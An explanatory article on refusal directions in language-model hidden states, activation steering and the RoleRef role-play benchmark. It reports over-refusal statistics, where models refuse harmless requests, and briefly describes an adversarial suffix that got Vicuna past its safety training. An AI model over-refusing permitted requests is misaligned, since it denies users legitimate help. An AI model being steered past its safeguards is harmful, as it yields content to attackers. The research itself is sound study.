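# Refusal Regions in Language Models and Activation Editing to Improve Refusals

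## Hidden states, refusals and activation editing

Chatbots built on large language models sometimes refuse a request because an answer would be harmful or break a policy, or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. While processing a request, the model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Hidden states that precede a refusal tend to fall in one area of the space of possible values, called the refusal region, while those that precede an answer tend to fall in another. Researchers study the refusal region to understand how refusal works and to change it. They can turn an answer into a refusal by altering hidden states as the model runs, without retraining the model.

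The terms "rejection region" and "direct response region" come from a study of how role-playing models respond to questions a character could not know the answer to. Most methods for altering hidden states come from separate work on harmful requests.

### Refusals and two kinds of mistake

A refusal is a reply that declines to give what the request asks for. A refusal is safety-based when, for example, someone asks how to dispose of evidence after committing a crime and the model replies that it can't help. Knowledge-based refusals include a model without access to the news saying it doesn't know who won a village election last night, and a reply pointing out that the question rests on a falsehood.

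Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered, such as a programmer's question about how to stop a Python process. A missed refusal is the opposite mistake, in which the model answers a request it should have refused, such as how to get rid of evidence. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives the Python question as an example of what a model without chat training may refuse once an experimenter starts its reply with an apology. The experiment used XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts worded much like dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

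Models faced a trade-off between the two mistakes, complying with harmful questions and refusing harmless ones, before anyone edited hidden states to fix them. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) put 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions to eight chat models and sampled 20 replies to each. Openchat-3.5 complied with 67% of the harmful questions, but with only 12% when Llama 2's official safety instructions were placed before each question. Llama-2-chat already complied with none of the harmful questions, and the same instructions raised its refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 21%.

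Such figures depend on how researchers identify refusals. For harmless questions, Zheng and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". For harmful questions, they used a second model to classify replies as safe or unsafe, because models sometimes open with a refusal phrase and then comply.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which works on each token's vector separately.

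The layers don't replace the vector they receive. Each reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. For any one token, ignoring some details of scaling:

h at layer l = embedding + the outputs of all the layers before l

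This vector h is the hidden state of that token at that layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the final layer, one more matrix turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

Since layers communicate by addition, a researcher who adds a vector to the residual stream is acting much as a layer does. The added vector stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no particular reason for the 412th number in a hidden state to mean anything by itself, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

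### The last tokens before the reply

A long request has many tokens, each with its own hidden state at every layer. Most refusal research looks at the hidden states of the last few tokens. In the usual kind of language model, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token is the only one whose hidden state can draw on all the rest. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as its reason for using the last token. Zheng and colleagues add that the model predicts the first token of its reply from this token's hidden state at the top layer.

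There is also a behavioural reason. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that an ordinary chat model begins its visible reply immediately, with "Sorry" or "Sure", so whether it refuses has to be settled by the boundary between request and reply. That boundary usually contains several tokens, because chat software wraps each request in a template that closes the user's turn and opens the model's. Researchers call the template tokens after the request "post-instruction tokens".

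The last of these tokens isn't always the most useful. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for the best token and layer for extracting a refusal vector in three models. In Gemma 2 2B it was the last token, at layer 15. In Llama 3.2 3B it was the fourth from last, at layer 12, and in Qwen 3 8B the eighth from last, at layer 20.

Choosing where to read the hidden states is harder in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before replying. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five replies for each chain. In all four models they studied, replies from the same chain agreed on whether to refuse much more than replies to the same prompt from different chains. The end of the prompt is therefore often too early to predict whether these models will refuse. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*,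 Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked an estimate of the probability of refusal through the whole chain. In poorly aligned reasoning models, it climbed, levelled off, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the reply, so a measurement taken slightly earlier would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

### Directions and probes in two dimensions

Real hidden states are too large to picture, so suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers. The hidden states average (3, 0) for requests that the model answers and (3, 2) for requests that it should refuse. The first number stands for everything that the two groups have in common, such as being questions in English, and the second separates them.

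Researchers often compare two vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To compute the cosine, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two averages in the example have a cosine of 9 / (3 × 3.61), or about 0.83. They point in fairly similar directions even though the groups differ, because the shared first number dominates. With 1,600 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, so even a value of 0.3 indicates a real relationship.

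Subtraction removes what the groups share. The difference in means is

d = (average h of refused requests) − (average h of answered requests)

which in the example is (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2). A vector of this kind is a refusal direction. Its length, 2, is the distance between the two averages. Some researchers discard the length. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes last-token hidden states from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, subtracts the averages, and divides the result by its own length. In the example that would leave (0, 1).

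The formula leaves open which requests go into which group. In *AlphaSteer*, a method for editing refusals, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) group prompts by whether the model refused or complied. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* groups them by whether the prompt is harmful, as do Cheng and colleagues. The two groupings differ only on harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers, which are the mistakes one would like to fix. The two-dimensional example groups requests by whether the model *should* refuse them, so a request that it should refuse may still sit low enough for the model to answer it.

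The subtraction also picks up every other difference between the groups. If the harmful prompts are longer, d partly encodes length. Zheng and colleagues guarded against this by writing their questions in pairs around the same verb (how to construct a false narrative, how to construct a sturdy bridge) and matching the lengths, which averaged 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. Pairing improves the data by making the two groups more alike, but it doesn't change the calculation. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, note that averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages.

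A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property from hidden states. Yin and colleagues used logistic regression, the most common choice:

P(refusal | h) = σ(Wᵀh + b)

The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With 256 training examples, their probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. In the two-dimensional example, a probe with W = (0, 4) and b = −4 gives a refusal probability of about 2% at (3, 0), 98% at (3, 2) and 50% halfway between them.

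The weights W also form a direction, which often differs from d because training a probe takes account of how the points scatter as well as where their averages lie. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two for knowledge-based refusals in Qwen3-1.7B. The difference in means picked up the topic and how recent the events were. The probe's direction corresponded mostly to the word "as", because the model's refusals nearly always opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe had therefore learned to detect when the model was about to write that opening, which makes it a good predictor of refusals but poor evidence that the model represents the limits of its own knowledge.

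### Reading and editing

The basic edit adds a multiple of the refusal direction to a hidden state:

h ← h + λd

Here λ is the editing strength. The edit moves the hidden state in the direction of refusal by λ times the distance between the two averages, and the model continues from there. Suppose a disguised harmful request lands at (3, 0.5), where the probe above gives a 12% chance of refusal. With λ = 0.5, the edit adds (0, 1), which moves the state to (3, 1.5) and raises the probability to 88%. The same edit moves an ordinary request from (3, 0) to (3, 1), where the chance of refusal is 50%. If a researcher has shortened d to length 1, λ has to be 1 to produce the same movement, so values of λ from different papers are comparable only if the length of d in each is known.

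The arithmetic holds only if the model's behaviour follows the probe, which has to be tested. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates reading hidden states from changing them. Reading a property from hidden states shows only a correlation, so to show that a direction affects behaviour, one has to change the hidden state and observe the output.

Their own experiment on the chat model Vicuna-13B shows that a model's hidden states can contain the information that an instruction is harmful even when the model complies with it. From 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, they derived a direction that separated the two kinds with over 90% accuracy on new examples. They then attached a string of nonsense text, designed to defeat the model's safety training, to harmful instructions. The model refused only 16% of these, but the direction still identified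 over 90% of them as harmful.

A low cosine between two refusal directions is also weak evidence that they work by different mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained refusal vectors. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections inside the model that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections identified for one vector were largely enough to produce another's effect.

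### From "Love" minus "Hate" to refusals

In the 2010s, before chat models, researchers were already doing arithmetic on learned vectors. They solved analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors, and made generated faces smile by shifting the faces' vectors in a particular direction. The first methods for text generation were laborious. A 2020 system used a separate classifier to adjust a language model's activations, and a 2022 method ran a new optimisation for each steering vector.

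In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (August 2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" hidden states from the "Love" ones at one layer, scaled the difference by an "injection coefficient" (the λ of the basic edit), and added the result to the hidden states while the model processed other text. With a vector for weddings, made in a similar way and added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings over 90% of the time, against about 2% without it.

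Zou and colleagues followed in October with a broader programme, representation engineering, which included a trial on refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction to Vicuna's hidden states raised refusals of harmful instructions with the nonsense suffix from 16% to 81%. Without any attack, the model already refused 99% of harmful instructions, and the edit did not raise that rate. It also caused over-refusal, as the share of harmless instructions that the model followed fell from 94% to 86%.

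A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, and included refusal among the seven behaviours they steered. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters. When they plotted the hidden states of Llama 2 7B Chat in two dimensions, those for refusing and non-refusing answers were mixed at layer 9 and visibly separate at layer 10. In the 13B model, adding the vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

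In January 2024, Zheng and colleagues fitted an explicit "refusal direction" using logistic regression on how often models refused each question. Later that year, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, made the difference in means the standard starting point. The field then grew quickly, and a survey by Wehner and colleagues in early 2025 counted over 100 papers from the preceding year. Steering vectors are attractive partly because they usually need less data than retraining, leave the model's parameters unchanged and take little compute to apply. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes these advantages in a study of why steering vectors so often fail to work as intended.

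## Refusal regions and direct-response regions in role-playing models

A role-playing model answers as a character described in the prompt. If the character is Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, and a user asks who murdered Harry Potter's parents, the model should decline, because Gandalf has never heard of Harry Potter. But the model learned the answer in training and may give it. In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) proposed the refusal region and the direct-response region to explain why models refuse some such questions and answer others. The final version appeared in July 2025 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

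### The RoleRef benchmark

To measure the problem, Liu and colleagues built RoleRef, a large set of questions for role-playing models. It extends TimeChara, an earlier set about what a character could know at a given point in a story. Some questions conflict with the role description in the prompt ("contextual conflicts"). Others conflict with story facts that the model has to recall from its weights ("parametric conflicts").

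| Query type | Kind of conflict | Example for Gandalf | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role setting | Contextual: the question belongs to another fictional world | Why did Aunt Petunia dye Dudley's old clothes for Harry Potter? | 16,455 |
| Role profile | Contextual: the question contradicts a statement in the description | How can I become as omnipotent as you? (The description states that he isn't omnipotent.) | 2,177 |
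| Factual knowledge | Parametric: the question contains a falsehood about the story | How did you use invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders? (He used none.) | 12,189 |
| Absent knowledge | Parametric: the character wasn't present at the event | Were you there when Goldberry said farewell to Frodo? | 2,104 |
| Non-conflict | None | Ordinary questions about the character's own story | 11,838 |

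The right reply is not always an outright refusal. Gandalf, for example, can respond to the Goldberry question by saying that he wasn't there. Liu and colleagues accept replies ranging from a flat refusal to a warning that the question may contain an error.

GPT-4o generated most of the questions. It used single facts from Wikipedia-based character descriptions for role-profile conflicts, and summaries of the novels for factual, absent-knowledge and non-conflict questions. For role-setting conflicts, the researchers took ordinary questions at random from characters in other series. They then checked 100 examples by hand and found that the source text supported 96% of the questions and that 93% of the model answers supplied with them were right for the character.

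### A gap between the prompt and the weights

GPT-4o also graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 on nine dimensions. Three cover general conversation (consistency, quality and factual accuracy), and four cover how well the reply fits the character's background, style, personality and abilities. Only two cover refusal: whether the reply recognises a falsehood in the question, and whether it declines to answer. The reported score is the average of all nine, so it isn't a refusal rate. A reply with zero on both refusal dimensions and full marks on the rest would still average 1.56. Scores below 1 therefore mean that replies also lost marks on other dimensions, as they do when a character answers a question beyond its abilities.

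| Model | Non-conflict | Role setting | Role profile | Factual knowledge | Absent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.49 | 1.38 |

When playing Gandalf, Llama-3.1-8B did almost perfectly on questions about Harry Potter but badly on questions about scenes Gandalf had missed. All 11 models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse on both kinds of parametric conflict than on either kind of contextual conflict.

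Other graders also found the gap, so it doesn't come from GPT-4o grading replies to questions it had written. Three other language models gave Llama-3-8B's replies 1.92 to 1.96 on role-setting conflicts, but only 0.77 to 0.95 on absent-knowledge conflicts. Five human readers who were fans of the novels gave them 1.94 and 1.02. The prompt already told the models to refuse questions beyond the character's knowledge, so the gap doesn't come from a lack of instructions either.

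These scores are for models from 2024 and earlier. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in a later version of their study, *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, which included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They put one error in each question to a character, such as the wrong inventor of the microscope in a question to Isaac Newton. None of the 21 models caught more than 65% of the errors. The models had more trouble catching errors about things the character should know than references to things beyond the character's knowledge.

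If the difficulty is recalling a fact from the weights, putting that fact in the prompt should help. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Concept Incongruence*, where they had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about US presidents. Llama-3.1-8B declined only 18.7% of questions about the period after the character's death, and it often declined and answered in the same reply. Playing Marie Curie, it wrote that it didn't know who the 46th president was, and then that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden. When the prompt gave the year of death and told the model to compare dates, the share it declined rose by 75.5 percentage points, to about 94%. The new prompt also contained stricter instructions, so the added fact may not explain the whole increase.

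But having the relevant facts in the prompt doesn't always prevent the problem. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes scenes in which a character overhears two people speaking Spanish and a companion asks what they said. The prompt contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows, which doesn't include Spanish. To account for lucky guesses, Zhang wrote two versions of each scene with different hidden facts, and measured how often replies mentioned the fact from their own version minus how often they mentioned the fact from the other. Across 11 open-weight models, this difference averaged 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear.

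The newest proprietary models mostly avoid the mistake. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored 1 point or less on Zhang's measure, and still used information the character was entitled to in about 99% of control scenes. The exception among the six was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages. Greater reasoning effort reduced that to 3. Good behaviour could also depend on formatting. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points on unheard speech when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. Whether a conflict lies in the prompt or in the weights therefore poorly predicts what a current model will do.

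### From probes and plots to two regions

Liu and colleagues examined the models' hidden states to find the cause of the gap. They trained a probe to distinguish conflicting questions from non-conflicting ones, and repeated this at different layers and with six random seeds. The probe was more accurate on contextual conflicts than on parametric ones. They concluded that the models detected conflicts with the prompt well but had trouble distinguishing parametric conflicts from ordinary questions.

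They then plotted the last-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B using t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Each character formed its own cluster, and characters from the same series lay near one another. A visible boundary separated questions with contextual conflicts from questions without conflicts, but most questions with parametric conflicts overlapped with those without conflicts. Plots for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B looked similar.

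Liu and colleagues interpreted the separate area in these plots as a refusal region, where the model refuses a question because it detects a conflict, and the area of overlap as a direct-response region, where the model answers without detecting one. On this account, a model playing Gandalf answers a question about his recommending the Prancing Pony inn, though he never recommended it, because the question's hidden state lies among those of questions the model can properly answer.

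### The formal definition describes a cone

An appendix to the paper defines the regions without reference to the plots. At a given layer, with hidden state h, refusal direction d and a threshold θ:

refusal region: cos(h, d) ≥ θ

direct-response region: cos(h, d) < θ

Liu and colleagues computed d as a difference in means over pairs of conflicting and non-conflicting questions, and set to zero any entry whose value varied too much across pairs.

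Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the refusal region contains every hidden state whose angle to d is at most arccos θ, which is 60 degrees when θ = 0.5. Multiplying a hidden state by a positive number doesn't change its angle, so the region also contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. For θ between 0 and 1, the region is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin and d along its axis. Everything outside the cone belongs to the direct-response region.

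A probe that uses a weighted sum has the same refusal direction as the cone, but its boundary is flat, so the two can classify the same point differently. In the two-dimensional example, d is (0, 2), and the average refused request, at (3, 2), has a cosine of 0.55 with d. If θ is 0.4, that point is inside the cone. The point (6, 2) is just as far along the refusal direction, so the example's probe gives it the same 98% chance of refusal, but its cosine is 0.32, which puts it outside the cone.

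A refusal direction is a vector, and by itself it doesn't determine which hidden states lead to refusals. A region is a set of hidden states, and a boundary is the surface between two regions, which may be flat, conical or more irregular. Liu and colleagues turn a direction into a cone-shaped region by choosing θ, which fixes the boundary. This cone is quite unlike the clusters in their plots, where each character occupies a separate patch.

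According to the appendix, a model is more likely to refuse when the hidden state is inside the cone. This claim about behaviour could be false for a particular d and θ. The threshold is also awkward in the paper's editing method, which changes a hidden state only when its cosine with d exceeds θ. Taken literally, the method edits only questions already in the refusal region.

### What a t-SNE plot can hide

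To make a plot, t-SNE first turns distances into weights. For a point x, each other point y gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far the neighbourhood of x extends. The weights around each point are then scaled to add up to 1. After that, t-SNE looks for positions on the page that give similar weights, using a slightly different formula for distances there.

The scaling step discards information. If every squared distance grows by the same amount, all the weights around a point shrink by the same factor, and the scaling cancels the change. Suppose squared distances are 1 within each of two groups and 4 between them, so that points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 104. Points in different groups are now only about 1.5% further apart than points in the same group, yet t-SNE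 can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that you can't tell how strongly the original data cluster, even from a perfectly clustered plot.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE can recover clusters that are well separated in the original data. But Bergam and colleagues found that in high-dimensional data, adding a single point at the mean can make two clear clusters disappear from the plot.

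The gap around contextual conflicts in RoleRef could thus be much smaller than it looks. The overlap of parametric conflicts with ordinary questions is even harder to interpret, because groups can be easy to distinguish without forming separate clusters. Suppose the first number in the two-dimensional example ranged from 0 to 100 depending on the character, while the second was still 0 for requests to answer and 2 for requests to refuse. A point's neighbours would mostly depend on the character, so the two kinds of request could appear mixed on the page, but a straight line would still separate them perfectly. Characters dominate Liu and colleagues' plots, so the hidden states could have a similar structure.

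### What the probe measured

A probe can find a separation that t-SNE misses, so it is better evidence about what hidden states contain. Liu and colleagues call their probe linear, but it passes the hidden state through a layer of 512 units before the output. If there is a nonlinear function between the layers, as is usual in such networks, the probe can learn a curved boundary. High accuracy would then show only that some boundary, possibly curved, separates the questions, whereas the formal definition relies on a single direction.

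Low accuracy is also ambiguous. The probe was trained on 200 non-conflict questions, 200 role-setting conflicts and 200 factual conflicts, but tested on all five query types, including absent-knowledge conflicts, which were not in the training set. Its accuracy on parametric conflicts is an average over factual and absent-knowledge questions, so a low figure could partly reflect differences in how the model represents the two. Training was also brief, with ten passes through 600 examples in batches of 512, or about 20 updates. A probe with more training might have been more accurate.

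The labels were based on the query type rather than the model's response, so the probe was trained to detect conflicting questions, including ones the model answered. The sources of the questions may have made some conflicts much easier to detect. Questions that conflict with Gandalf's setting come from other series and contain names such as Dudley, and role-profile conflicts come from Wikipedia-based descriptions. Both kinds of parametric conflict come from summaries of the novels, as do the non-conflict questions. The conflicts that were easier to detect are therefore the ones whose sources differ from those of the non-conflict questions. A probe could use differences in names, topic or wording without detecting any conflict, and the same differences could produce the gap in the t-SNE plots.

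A fairer comparison would use questions from the same scenes. The benchmark in *Staying In Character* (2026) has 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels, sorted by whether the character could have known the answer at that point in the story. The character should refuse 1,944 of them. A probe trained on questions like these would have fewer irrelevant clues to use.

Bai and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of the final token. When the prompt was "Tell me something about" a historical figure, a probe could tell whether the person was dead or alive with nearly 100% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt told the model that it was that person, accuracy levelled off at about 85%. Role-play seems to make the information harder to read, which fits the idea that models miss some conflicts. But the model declined only 18.7% of questions about later presidents, far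 below the probe's 85% accuracy. Part of the difference may be that the model must also compare the date of death with the date in the question to decline correctly, and probes were worse at identifying whether someone was alive in years close to the death.

### Separation is not yet a cause of refusal

The original study contains some evidence against a simple link between separation and refusal. Qwen2-7B's plot separated contextual conflicts as clearly as the other plots did, yet the model scored only 1.39 on role-setting conflicts, compared with 1.97 for Llama-3.1-8B. Its hidden states seem to have distinguished these questions without reliably producing good refusals.

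Later experiments also suggest that models answer questions even after recognising that the character shouldn't be able to. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models playing Shakespeare whether they knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, they asked who had taught her chess, with "I cannot answer that question" as one of five options. Across all characters, Llama-3.1-8B correctly denied knowledge 94.1% of the time but abstained on only 37.5% of the factual questions. The corresponding rates were 86.9% and 45.2% for GPT-5.5, and 94.0% and 64.4% for Gemini-3.5-Flash. The correct answer to the questions about whether the character knew someone was always "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would look more aware than it was.

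Questions about people from outside the character's world were especially hard in this test. Llama-3.1-8B denied knowing the person and then failed to abstain in 60.9% of cases, compared with 41.0% for questions about modern concepts. The questions about people closely resemble the role-setting conflicts in RoleRef, on which the same model scored 1.97. The multiple-choice format, which shows the model the true answer, may explain some of the difference between the two tests.

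Zhang found the same pattern with facts in the prompt. When asked out of character, 10 of the 11 open-weight models correctly stated in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand the speech. Where models had answered this correctly, their in-character replies still used the hidden fact at a rate 68 points above the guessing baseline. These behavioural tests don't show that the same information was active in the hidden states when the model spoke as the character, but they make it risky to infer from a missed refusal that the model failed to detect the conflict.

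The choice of layer is also a problem, because separation in a last-layer plot may reflect a result that earlier layers have already computed. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last-layer hidden state, so the state before "I don't know" has to differ from the state before an answer.

A causal test would keep the question fixed and change only the hidden state, preferably at a middle layer. Researchers could take absent-knowledge questions that the model answers, move their hidden states into the cone and count how many replies become refusals. They could also move refused questions out of the cone and count the answers. Shifts of equal length in random directions would serve as a control, because any large disturbance might spoil a reply. Replies would have to change mainly as the hidden state crossed the cone's surface to show that the cone matters, and not just the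 direction. Liu and colleagues added the refusal direction to hidden states, and scores on conflicting questions mostly rose. This supports an effect of the direction but doesn't show that refusals begin at the boundary they defined.

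## Shifting requests toward refusal by adding a vector

If a role-playing model answers a question because the question's hidden state lies in the direct-response region, moving the state toward the refusal region should make the model decline. Liu and colleagues built an editing method on this idea. It adds a refusal direction to the hidden state at each layer, but only when the state passes a test called a gate. They took the approach from earlier work some of them had done on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

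### Computing the direction

For each character, Liu and colleagues ran N conflicting and N non-conflicting questions through the model and recorded the hidden states at every layer. In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, they specified that the states came from the last token and that the conflicting questions clashed with the role, such as a question to Gandalf about Aunt Petunia. They chose such questions because models detect the conflict and refuse, so the hidden states should contain whatever accompanies a refusal.

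At each layer, the method subtracts the states within each pair and averages the differences:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(conflicting) − hᵢ(non-conflicting)

d = (Δh₁ + Δh₂ + … + Δh_N) / N

Some entries of d may be large only because a few pairs differed a lot. The method therefore sets an entry to zero if its variance across the N differences exceeds a threshold τ, which gives the filtered direction d′.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose four pairs give the differences (2.0, 1.9), (−1.6, 2.1), (1.4, 2.2) and (−0.6, 1.8). Their average is (0.3, 2). The second entry is close to 2 in every pair, with a variance of 0.025. The first entry is positive in two pairs and negative in the other two, with a variance of 2.13, and its average of 0.3 is probably an accident of the sample. With τ = 1, the filter sets the first entry to 0, giving d′ = (0, 2).

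How the questions are paired affects this filter but not the average. If each conflicting question resembled its partner in length and wording, those features would mostly cancel within the pair, so the variances would shrink and more entries would pass. The filter also tests each entry separately, even though a single entry of a hidden state may not represent anything on its own.

### The gate in numbers

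When a new question arrives, the method compares its hidden state with d′ at each layer:

if cos(h, d′) > θ, then h ← h + λd′

Otherwise it leaves the state alone. The paper doesn't give the values of N, τ, θ or λ, so suppose that θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. The edit then adds (0, 1). Three questions show what the gate does:

| Question | Hidden state | Cosine with d′ | Result with the gate | Result without the gate |
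|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, partly recognised | (3, 1.2) | 0.37 | (3, 2.2), cosine 0.59 | (3, 2.2), cosine 0.59 |
| Conflicting, mostly missed | (3, 0.5) | 0.16 | unchanged | (3, 1.5), cosine 0.45 |
| Ordinary | (3, 0) | 0 | unchanged | (3, 1), cosine 0.32 |

Without the gate, the edit would move all three questions past the threshold, including the ordinary one, which the model should answer. The gate prevents that over-refusal, but it also blocks the edit for the question at (3, 0.5), where it is most needed. By the probe from the earlier example, the chance of refusal for that question stays at 12%, so the model would probably answer it. The edit does raise the chance of refusal from 69% to 99% for the question that the model would probably have refused anyway.

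### Can the edit move a question between regions?

The same problem arises with other numbers. Adding a positive multiple of d′ increases the hidden state's component along d′ and leaves the rest unchanged, so it raises the cosine unless the state already points exactly along d′. An edited state therefore can't leave the refusal region. In the paper's formulas, the gate and the region use the same θ, so every edited state also starts inside the region, and no edit at a single layer moves a question across the boundary. Yet Liu and colleagues describe the method as shifting conflicting questions from the direct-response region toward the refusal region.

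The two can be reconciled if the gate and the region have different thresholds. The paper's history makes this plausible. In the first version, Liu and colleagues did not formally define the regions, and described a similarity above the threshold as a sign that the question was likely to conflict. A later version added the definition in an appendix, using the same letter θ. Different thresholds would produce the behaviour the paper describes. For example, if the gate opened at 0.1 and the refusal region began at 0.3, the question at (3, 0.5) would pass the gate and move to a cosine of 0.45, inside the region, while the ordinary question at (3, 0) would not move.

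This works only if the conflicting questions that a model fails to refuse are measurably closer to d′ than ordinary questions are. But Liu and colleagues attribute missed refusals to overlap between the hidden states of the two kinds of question. The more these overlap, the less any cosine threshold can separate them. Later methods use more selective gates.

The edit could also build up across layers. Suppose the question at (3, 1.2) passes the gate at a middle layer, and later layers would normally subtract (0, 0.6) from it. Without the edit, it would finish at (3, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.20, outside the refusal region. With one edit, it would finish at (3, 1.6), with a cosine of 0.47, inside the region, even though no single edit moves it across the boundary. The paper partly supports this reading by describing the edits as guiding the model gradually, layer by layer.

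A question that passes the gate at one layer becomes more likely to pass at the next, because the added vector stays in the residual stream. If d′ were the same at ten consecutive layers and λ were 0.5, a question that passed every time would have its activations moved by five times the distance between the two averages. A small λ can therefore have a large total effect, and a small difference between two questions at an early layer can lead to many edits for one and none for the other. A question that stays below θ at every layer is not edited at all.

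A simpler possibility is that the edit mostly strengthens weak refusals. By definition, a model is only more inclined to refuse inside the region, so it will still answer some questions there, and pushing their representations further in could turn those answers into refusals. This fits the results for Qwen2-7B, which scored poorly on role-setting conflicts before editing even though its hidden states separated them clearly. Editing raised its score on them from 1.39 to 1.91, by far the largest gain on any query type in any of the four models.

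The inequality might also be a misprint, and the method may actually edit states *below* θ. It would then push ordinary questions toward refusal, and λ would have to be very small because their scores hardly changed. The same would be true if θ were so low that nearly every question exceeded it.

A count of the questions of each type that passed the gate at each layer would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report one. Liu et al. released their code, and a colleague who hadn't worked on the method installed it and got almost identical results. The threshold and the direction of the inequality in that code would show which rule produced the published scores.

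### Results on RoleRef

Liu and colleagues tested the edit on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and compared it with three alternatives. Prompting tells the model to refuse questions beyond the character's knowledge. Full fine-tuning continues training all of the model's 7 to 8 billion weights on RoleRef questions and replies. LoRA freezes those weights and trains small additional matrices, which here contained 5 to 7 million numbers. Editing trains nothing. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average scores (out of 2) over the four models were:

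| Method | Non-conflict | Role setting | Role profile | Factual knowledge | Absent knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.54 |

Editing had the highest average score. Its clearest advantage was on ordinary questions, where it scored 0.01 lower than prompting, while full fine-tuning scored 0.12 lower and LoRA 0.15 lower. Its refusals were no better than LoRA's, which averaged about 1.47 across the four kinds of conflict, compared with about 1.46 for editing. LoRA did better on both kinds of conflict with knowledge in the weights, which models had the most trouble with to begin with.

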